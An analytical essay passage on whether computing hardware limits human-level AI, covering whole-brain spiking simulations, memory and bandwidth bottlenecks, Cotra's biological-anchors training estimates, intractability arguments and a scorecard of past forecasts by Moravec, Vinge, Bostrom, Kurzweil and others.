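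The model had more than ten trillion adjustable values, too many to fit one by one, so Lu and colleagues fitted a network of 200 million neurons to the scans. They worked out a distribution of connection strengths for each group of neurons and drew the large network's values from those distributions. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times.

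The researchers also tried to link the network to a mental task. A volunteer in a scanner looked at 18 pleasant scenes and rated each one from 0 to 10. The network never received the pictures. Instead, the researchers injected currents into three of its regions to make the activity there match the volunteer's. The simulated scans then correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. The researchers also trained a separate statistical formula to predict the ratings from the volunteer's real brain activity, then applied it to the simulated activity. After they dropped two trials, the predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.655.

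This is a reasonable check that the simulated scans resemble the real ones. It is very weak evidence that the network was judging pictures, because the network's input came from a brain that had already seen them and the formula came from the volunteer's ratings.

CerebroSim uses the same kind of neuron and a similar design. Scans set the number of neurons in each small block of brain and the chance of connections between blocks. The program gives each synapse a random strength and delay, which never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought the biological evidence was too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain. They show two patterns of activity, one normal and one epileptic, in 5,638 neurons from a region that processes touch. In the epileptic version, some groups of neurons fire in irregular clusters. Simulating this activity could be useful for studying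 disease, but the network performs no task.

One way CerebroSim can save memory is by discarding its synapses and regenerating them when needed from a seed, a number from which a fixed procedure always produces the same random sequence. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. Regeneration works because the synapses are random and fixed, so the wiring contains little information. If the network had learned something, the program would have to store the changes, because the seed could not reproduce them.

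Lu and colleagues may have saved memory in a similar way. They describe tables that list each synapse's type, strength and source neuron, but Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the platform does not store individual synapses. The amount of memory available supports this second account. Divided among 47.8 trillion synapses, the GPUs' memory comes to about 37 bits each, and identifying the source neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, which would leave almost no room for the synapse's type and strength.

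### Processors waiting for data

The GPUs that Lu and colleagues used had a combined theoretical peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s, slightly more than the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. The simulation still ran slower than real time, even with the simplest kind of spiking neuron. Each chip had a theoretical peak of about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s but reached less than a thousandth of that when adding up incoming spikes. Few neurons fire at any moment, and their targets are scattered across memory, so a processor spends most of its time fetching small pieces of data. Lu and colleagues conclude that memory and communication limit the simulation more than arithmetic does.

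CerebroSim has the same difficulty. Its 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16, or 1.1 per cent of that peak. Feng and colleagues found that the average message between processes contained only 357 bytes, while a network link typically needs packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. They put much of their work into bundling small messages and sending them early, while the processors were busy with other calculations. The whole-brain network also needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory.

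The imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it stood in 2004, with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024:

| | Earth Simulator | El Capitan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing, FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10^13 | 1.74 × 10^18 | 42,400-fold |
| Memory, bytes | 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^15 | 540-fold |

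Earth Simulator had about a quarter of a byte of memory for each FLOP/s, and El Capitan has about three thousandths of a byte. Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS equals one byte for each instruction per second. Data transfer speeds have also lagged behind processing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by about 110 and link bandwidth by about 29.

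The hardware surplus in step 4 of Vinge's argument therefore depends on what the program needs. Two decades of progress have produced an enormous surplus if a mind's software mostly does arithmetic on data already in the processor, but a far smaller one if it has to store and search through a brain's worth of synapses. If one copy of such a program filled Earth Simulator's memory, El Capitan could hold 540 copies, not 42,400, and would have trouble running them all at full speed.

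### Hardware is ahead of the data

A human-sized simulation is still within reach. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to run brain emulations in real time at two levels of detail. The simpler version uses the same kind of neuron as CerebroSim. The more complex one gives each neuron five compartments with realistic ion channels, and synapses that strengthen or weaken briefly with use. A single modern GPU could run the 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* or the 140,000 of a fruit fly. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would need a very large one, but xAI's Colossus, an AI cluster that had 100,000 GPUs when they made the comparison, would be large enough.

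These estimates are probably low. They assume that the links between chips don't slow the calculation, which Zanichelli and colleagues admit may be false, and they leave out long-term learning, glia and the slower chemical signals. But a program that updated synapses only when a spike arrived could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude.

The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), states that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The worm is the best evidence for this. Its network would fit easily on one chip, but Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* says that people have been trying to simulate it for more than 25 years. The best models now reproduce some specific behaviours. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for most of that time, but the diagram doesn't show how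 strong each connection is or how each cell responds. According to one analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, learning a highly predictive model of the worm from recordings alone would take almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

There isn't even a wiring diagram of the human brain. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to trace its connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Imaging an entire brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain, so researchers would have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades.

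### Size without organisation

McCarthy's point about slow motion applies to these simulations. A mind running 65 times slower than real time would take about an hour to do a minute's thinking. If brain-sized hardware and a brain-sized network were all that was missing, the human-scale runs should have shown some intelligence, however slow, but nobody has reported any.

It would have been very surprising if the human-scale simulations had produced a mind. Randomly shuffling the numbers inside a trained language model would not change its size or the amount of computation it uses, but its output would become gibberish. The simulations resemble the shuffled model more than the trained one. They show that computers can run networks of this size, and they are evidence against the idea that a mind appears once a network is big enough. Vinge's main argument doesn't depend on that idea, since he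 expected the software to be hard to find.

The evidence is limited even against the claim that size alone is enough for intelligence. Lu and colleagues took their timings from a run of four simulated seconds, which is too short for even a person to show much intelligence. A fairer experiment would give the network the ability to learn, a simulated body and a childhood. At 65 times slower than real time, a twenty-year upbringing would take 1,300 years. Hardware is still a serious obstacle to that experiment, though no longer the main obstacle to running the network for a few seconds.

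Smaller networks with more realistic wiring have produced more recognisable brain activity than CerebroSim. Whole-brain models of the fruit fly, which use its measured connections, reproduce known patterns of circuit activity with about 600,000 times fewer neurons. Realistic wiring can help at large scale too. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, laid out according to anatomical studies. When its builders tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, its output cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range seen in animals. This reflex is a specific function, though far from thought. The network ran 578 times slower than real time. Nobody has yet run a human-scale network with the organisation of a real human brain, so the claim that such a network would think is untested.

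A defender of the hardware argument can reply that simulating neurons is a wasteful route to intelligence. Most participants in the 2007 emulation workshop expected that emulating a brain would take at least a thousand times as much computation as Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match its abilities. Most of the extra computation would go into reproducing biology. Max Schons, who led the work on the State of Brain Emulation Report, told the Allen Institute that language models replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture. The failure of a random network of spiking neurons is not evidence about what such programs can do.

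I think the reply is right, but it leaves step 3 dependent on more than hardware. Emulation appeals to people who believe in hardware because, in principle, someone could measure a brain well enough to run a copy of it without a theory of intelligence. Step 3 would then depend on microscopes and recordings, which don't automatically improve when computers do, instead of on someone finding a program or a way to train one. If those measurements take decades while computers keep improving, there could be more than enough hardware by the time the first emulation works, and its owners could run as many copies as memory and bandwidth allowed.

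## How much computation does it take to train a human-level mind?

Hardware fast enough to run a human-level mind may be far too slow to train one. Suppose a human-level program needs 10^15 FLOP/s to think at human speed. A computer of exactly that speed could run the finished program immediately, but training the program on it would take about 32,000 years if training required 10^27 FLOP, and about a trillion years if it required 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

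Both totals are estimates from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also published Carlsmith's report. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as a model powerful enough to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. This definition is economic, but she thought a single model could probably meet it only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

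Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took six quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors, and adjusted each one for the shortcomings of existing methods. She then weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to give the right answer.

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
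| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
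| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that training would take even more computation than the evolution anchor. Some later accounts get the weights wrong. A summary by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives 15 per cent to short horizons and 20 per cent to long ones, which reverses Cotra's figures.

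### Brain-sized neural networks

Cotra put most weight on the three neural network anchors, which share one formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

For the first term she used 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than nature's. A "second of experience" is as much as a person would process in one second, however fast the computer runs.

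The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In typical networks each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs, and Cotra reckoned that a network would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with human reading, speech and reactions. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which gives the network 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. A formula based on earlier training results then says how many examples such a network needs:

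1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 examples

The middle term, seconds per example, is what she calls the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience has to go by before the training process can tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A model that runs a company might not find out for years. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the whole calculation is:

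10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

This is close to her long-horizon median of 10^38, which she took from a full probability distribution instead of single values. Her short horizons run from 1 second to 17 minutes, medium horizons from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long horizons from about 9 hours to 32 years.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for long horizons begins with the observation that models trained by the standard method learn very slowly compared with people, and that this had changed little over decades of use. Researchers might therefore have to train a model to be a good learner rather than write a better learning method by hand. But it takes months to find out whether a learner can pick up a skill that needs months of study. In natural selection, which presumably shaped the human ability to learn, feedback came about once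 a generation.

There are several ways around this. People can rate a model's individual steps before the final result is known, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefit shows. Some long tasks break down into short pieces of reasoning. A model may also do well enough with short-range skills alone. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It beat strong human players because its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

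A realistic training run would mix short and long examples, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a rule that gives a fixed share of the examples to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that share from 80 per cent to 20 per cent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, so training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. No experiment in 2020 could show which mix a transformative model would need.

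More evidence is now available, but it is hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, and increasingly hours, without being human-level. However, the tasks a model can finish may differ in length from the examples it learned from. If a model trained mostly to predict the next word can do work that takes people hours, then short-range training carries over to longer tasks, which supports the anchors that require less compute. But companies also train models directly on longer tasks, so it is unclear how much has carried over.

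Training that takes a lot of computation would also change the source of the surplus hardware in Vinge's argument. He expected the surplus to build up while programmers searched for the software, but training would create one even without that delay. A computer that performs 3 × 10^34 FLOP in a year runs at about 10^27 FLOP/s, and the finished model needs only 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed. The computer could therefore do enough arithmetic for a hundred billion copies, though memory and bandwidth would allow fewer. At the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 30,000 copies.

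### Could a network be as compact as a genome?

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list the strengths of 10^14 or more synapses. Evolution therefore searched through small sets of instructions for growing large brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the speed of 10^16 FLOP/s and the long horizon but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer training examples, so the median estimate of training computation falls from 10^38 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

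But no one knows how to design such a network. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at a time instead of a hundred or fewer, and Cotra doubted that researchers could manage this without understanding how genes build a brain.

She also tested the idea on a smaller problem. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. Suppose a model of roughly mouse-brain size needed only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, and learned from one-hour examples how to pick up unfamiliar video games. Training it would take 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8, or about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost less than $3 million in 2020. Researchers had tried, with little success, to train models that learn new skills. If the genome's size determined how much training was needed, she reasoned, somebody should have succeeded. She still gave the anchor a 10 per cent weight, mainly because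 the genome's size might indicate how much of a mind's training needs long examples.

### Passing a lifetime's computation

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six. Cotra assumed that a person reaches peak productivity at about 32, after 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain has by then performed:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, or a tenth of a lifetime. Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks the field, estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), or 20 and 500 lifetimes. Larger training runs have probably happened since. According to Epoch data cited by Astral Codex Ten, the compute available for a leading training run grows 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest run of October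 2026.

The 10^24 FLOP mark is uncertain because estimates of the brain's computation vary. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, but Grok 4's training used more than even the top of that range. A brain would have to perform more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a lifetime to take more computation than Grok 4's training.

Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 could learn the full range of work that people can, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods of 2023 or 2025. It could still be enough with a better method, because it is enough for a child. If the right learning program would be about as efficient as a child's brain, the hardware to train it now exists.

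Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough with the methods of 2020. She set the anchor's median at about a thousand times the brain's figure, partly because models need much more data than people do. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players train for a few years.

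The same total computation can also be used to learn in very different ways. A reader takes in about three tokens a second, so a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per token, while also seeing, hearing and moving. OpenAI used less than a hundredth of that per token to train GPT-3, but on far more text than a person reads. Training a model like GPT-3 with more lifetimes' worth of computation won't necessarily produce what the brain's way of learning does.

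Children also start with some inborn abilities, which Cotra mentions may include some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. The 10^24 FLOP figure leaves out the computation evolution used to produce whatever is inborn. The genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, which limits how much detailed knowledge can be inborn, but it could still encode a very good learning method, and that might be the hardest part to find.

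The comparison must also account for efficiency gains since 2020, because Cotra's medians assume that year's methods. Astral Codex Ten cites another Epoch estimate, that algorithmic progress triples training efficiency each year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about 240-fold over five years, and Grok 4's training would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime median and roughly a hundredth of the short-horizon median. The result is very rough, because measurements of the efficiency gain differ by as much as a factor of ten depending on the task. It still makes the lifetime anchor look less likely than it did in 2020, though half of that anchor's probability lies above its median.

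Cotra already thought the lifetime anchor unlikely because several companies could have afforded 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP in 2020. If that were enough to train a machine that could transform the economy, she would have expected someone to have done it. She therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and discounted values up to 10^27. This removed about 30 per cent of the anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28. The argument is reasonable for methods that companies already had, but it doesn't rule out an undiscovered method that needs little computation.

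### Replaying evolution

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation in the nervous systems of animals from the first neurons to modern humans. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She guessed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

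10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Astral Codex Ten wrongly gives 10^45 for the same anchor. Cotra's calculation and her median are both 10^41, which is also the figure Ahuja and Schmidt quote in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They tried to check it by starting from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and assuming that animals turned energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or brain does. This gave ceilings of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. They presented the work as an unpolished draft, so the close agreement is only weak evidence for Cotra's figure.

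Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made an earlier, similar estimate from insects in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They allowed for 10^25 neurons alive at a time and calculated that simulating a billion years of them within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on the detail of the neuron model. Over a year, these rates total about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's 10^41. However, the low end looks too low. The simplest model they mention takes about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, so running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than life would need 10^34 FLOP/s, not 10^31.

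No computer will be able to perform that much computation soon. Shulman and Bostrom thought that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough for a straightforward simulation of evolution. But engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acted on parasites and immune systems, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and selection often favoured animals that matured early over animals that learned well. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding these inefficiencies would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra adds that wild populations were probably much larger than a search for intelligence needs. She also notes that training AlphaStar took less computation than all animal brains together perform in a second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

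Simulating the environment, however, could increase the computation required. Evolution took place in the physical world, but an engineer would have to compute the world the simulated animals live in. If that world had to be accurate down to its molecules, the computation would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

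Cotra gave about 90 per cent odds that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020's methods, given suitable data and training environments. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends her method because it estimates how much compute would be plenty even on pessimistic assumptions. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute trial and error on that scale, and that data and training environments may be the harder problem.

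### What if evolution was lucky?

Using evolution's computation as an upper bound assumes that a similar search would succeed again. Human existence is weak evidence for this. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. Observers in either world would find that evolution had produced them, because planets where it failed have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, so they would find the same thing however unlikely success was.

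If one Earth-sized search takes 10^41 FLOP and one search in a thousand succeeds, the anchor rises to 10^44 FLOP, the expected compute for one success. If only one in 10^1000 succeeds, no physically possible computer would be enough.

The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason from their own existence. The Self-Indication Assumption treats an observer as a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. A world where intelligence evolves easily contains many more observers, so one's own existence as an observer is evidence for that world, and the objection mostly disappears. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. The rival Self-Sampling Assumption treats an observer as a random pick from those who actually exist. It doesn't favour worlds merely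 for having more observers, so the argument has to rest on the fossil record and the abilities of other animals.

Octopuses and crows both solve novel problems, although their last common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like creature. Humans don't descend from either, so human existence didn't depend on their becoming clever. Their intelligence therefore suggests that evolution can get that far from a worm without extraordinary luck. It doesn't show that the last step, from a crow's or a chimpanzee's abilities to a human's, is easy. Evolution may also have been lucky earlier, if the shared ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many particular ways intelligence might be hard to evolve, but not the general possibility that it is hard. The evolutionary argument should still raise confidence in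 human-level AI, though by less than its supporters assumed.

The objection is much weaker against the lifetime anchor. Billions of children have learned to think in about 10^9 seconds each, and luck can't explain that many successes. Any extraordinary luck must have come earlier, in the evolution of the genome they started with. Engineers can also guide their search by studying working brains, and they have trained networks that already do some of what brains do. Those networks are evidence about the difficulty of the problem that doesn't depend on how humans came to exist.

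### A proof that no hardware is enough?

All six anchors assume that some attainable amount of training would work. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, however, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation. On their view, any AI systems that companies build in the near future are at best "decoys".

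The argument starts with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks a suitable behaviour for new situations. The program only has to do slightly better than choosing at random, which would succeed 10 per cent of the time if one behaviour in ten were suitable. Her method for finding the program may fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success isn't vanishingly small.

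The proof then connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of bit strings, each labelled yes or no, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable under widely believed but unproven assumptions.

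If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. She would run the method on the supplied data and test whether the resulting program beat coin-tossing. Success would show that a perfect predictor exists, and repeated failure would show that it doesn't. Since nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. Because real engineers work with worse data than Dr. Ingenia's, they argue that the real problem is at least as hard as hers.

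Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof requires more of a learning method than the thought experiment does. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour, while the proof needs one that works on every source from which a computer can quickly generate samples, because Perfect-vs-Chance may involve very strange data.

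He replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels on photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition, and the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would also show that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The flaw leaves only the much older result that some quickly computable patterns are impossible to learn quickly from examples. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards, produces such patterns. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A record of chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues do exclude sources that no computer could sample from quickly, but Guerzhoy points out that this still allows endless patterns that no human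 would produce.

Repairing the proof would be difficult because its defenders would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to show that behaviour fitting that description is hard to learn. They might argue that people can carry out arbitrary procedures with pencil and paper, including encryption. But if the training data includes the intermediate steps, the procedure may become easy to learn, and if the data leaves out a secret key, the failure to predict the output is neither surprising nor interesting. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of any learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Image recognition succeeded partly because engineers chose networks whose bias suits natural images, and a network whose bias suits human behaviour might exist too. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it does,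 or that human-like behaviour is learnable.

Children look like a counterexample to the theorem, since they acquire human behaviour with the modest amount of computation a brain can do. A defender could answer that children start from a genome that evolution found through a huge search, or by luck. That answer is consistent, but it moves the difficulty from learning to finding the starting point, and the theorem doesn't cover how many FLOP that would take.

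Gwern Branwen argues more generally in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that intractability results don't rule out AI. These results usually describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows as problems get larger. A useful mind rarely needs to solve those cases exactly. It can accept good approximations, use methods that usually work, or change the task to avoid the difficulty. Humans face the same mathematical limits and are intelligent anyway. Finding the shortest route through a set of places, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route through 1.9 million places that is less than 0.1 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

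Only part of this applies to van Rooij and colleagues. Their theorem already allows approximation, since Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance, so the argument that rough answers are good enough doesn't refute it. Gwern's distinction between the hardest cases and the useful ones does apply, and is essentially Guerzhoy's objection. But it doesn't guarantee that the useful cases are easy, because ordinary cases can be hard too. Encryption, for example, depends on ordinary messages being hard to crack.

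Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no computer model can capture, and that a machine would have to work in open-ended surroundings where past averages don't reliably predict the future. They also dismiss rising test scores, partly because test questions have leaked into training data. If they are right, neither 10^28 nor 10^41 FLOP would help, because the obstacle isn't a lack of computation. But a machine doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do to be as capable as a person. People can't predict each other that well either, and they cope with open-ended surroundings without an exact model of them.

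## How have forecasts based on hardware turned out?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have combined estimates of the brain's computation with the growth of computing power to predict when machines will match people. Most of these forecasts involve two dates, one for sufficient hardware and one for the intelligence itself. The hardware dates have been fairly accurate. Most of the intelligence dates are still in the future, though several are only a few years away.

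Moravec reviewed his predictions in 2004. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* (1998), he raised the estimate to 10^14 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. He described these as his expectations for human-level robots, so he expected human-level intelligence by the same dates as the hardware.

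Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years. Bostrom argued that superhuman intelligence could arrive by 2033 but later explained that he had only meant to set out the case for that date. In 2008 he put the probability that it would arrive by then below 50 per cent.

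Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by about 2020, and that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power, and in 2011 his estimates of when human-level AI would arrive averaged 2028.

The two most recent forecasts start from training compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of 2053, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy also accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that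 can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

| Forecast | Hardware threshold | Hardware date | Hardware outcome | Date for human-level or superhuman AI | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations/s for $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | Met by 2020 | Same as hardware | Open until 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 operations/s for $1,000 | About 2030 | Speed met early, memory far short | Same as hardware | Open |
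| Vinge, 1993 | Equal to a brain, no figure | 2002 to 2032 (majority view at the 1992 workshop) | Depends on the brain estimate | 2005 to 2030 | Not before 2005; open until 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations/s in the top supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 for the low figure, 2015 to 2024 for the high one | Both met | Possibly by 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations/s for $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of about 100 or more | 2029 | Open |
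| Legg, 2011 | None separate | None separate | – | 2028 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP of training | Varies by anchor | Growth faster than forecast | 2053 | Open, but looks late |
| Davidson, 2023 | About 10^36 FLOP of training with 2022 methods | None separate | Growth faster than forecast | 2043 | Open, but looks late |

### The hardware mostly came on time

Bostrom's hardware dates were the most accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second in 2005, and El Capitan was well past 10^17 by 2024. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12, so the record speed doubled about every 16 months from then to 2024, close to the middle of his range of 12 to 18 months. He doubted that Moore's law would be very useful for predicting more than about fifteen years ahead, but the trend for the largest machines lasted longer, partly because governments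 paid for bigger ones.

Moravec's 1998 forecast was too cautious about speed. Nvidia's RTX 4080 Super, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2024, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. But the card has only 16 gigabytes of memory, and Moravec estimated that matching the brain would also take 100 terabytes, about 6,000 times as much. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. The same card came out four years after his date and had only a hundredth of the speed he predicted.

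Moravec also kept raising the requirement. In 1974, when his estimate was still 10^12, he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the end of the decade he expected a supercomputer to reach that level in about twenty, given the kind of effort weapons laboratories put into computing. The fastest machine of 1997 fits that forecast well, but by then he had raised the figure to 10^13 and was about to raise it again. He had reasons for each change, but a requirement that can change tenfold in a decade is hard to use for setting dates.

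Forecasting the software was harder. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them by about 2012, but they didn't. He also thought that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. The networks that transformed AI after 2012 used backpropagation on a far larger scale. If human-level AI does arrive by 2033, it will probably rely much more on backpropagation than on learning methods copied from the brain.

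### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast?

Cotra knew far more about modern AI than the earlier forecasters, but her date now looks about twenty years too late, according to Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of her forecast in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's model against data from Epoch AI.

The error was in the growth of effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If researchers have twice as much compute and need half as much for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Alexander gives these yearly growth rates:

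| | Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold (implied by the other two) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

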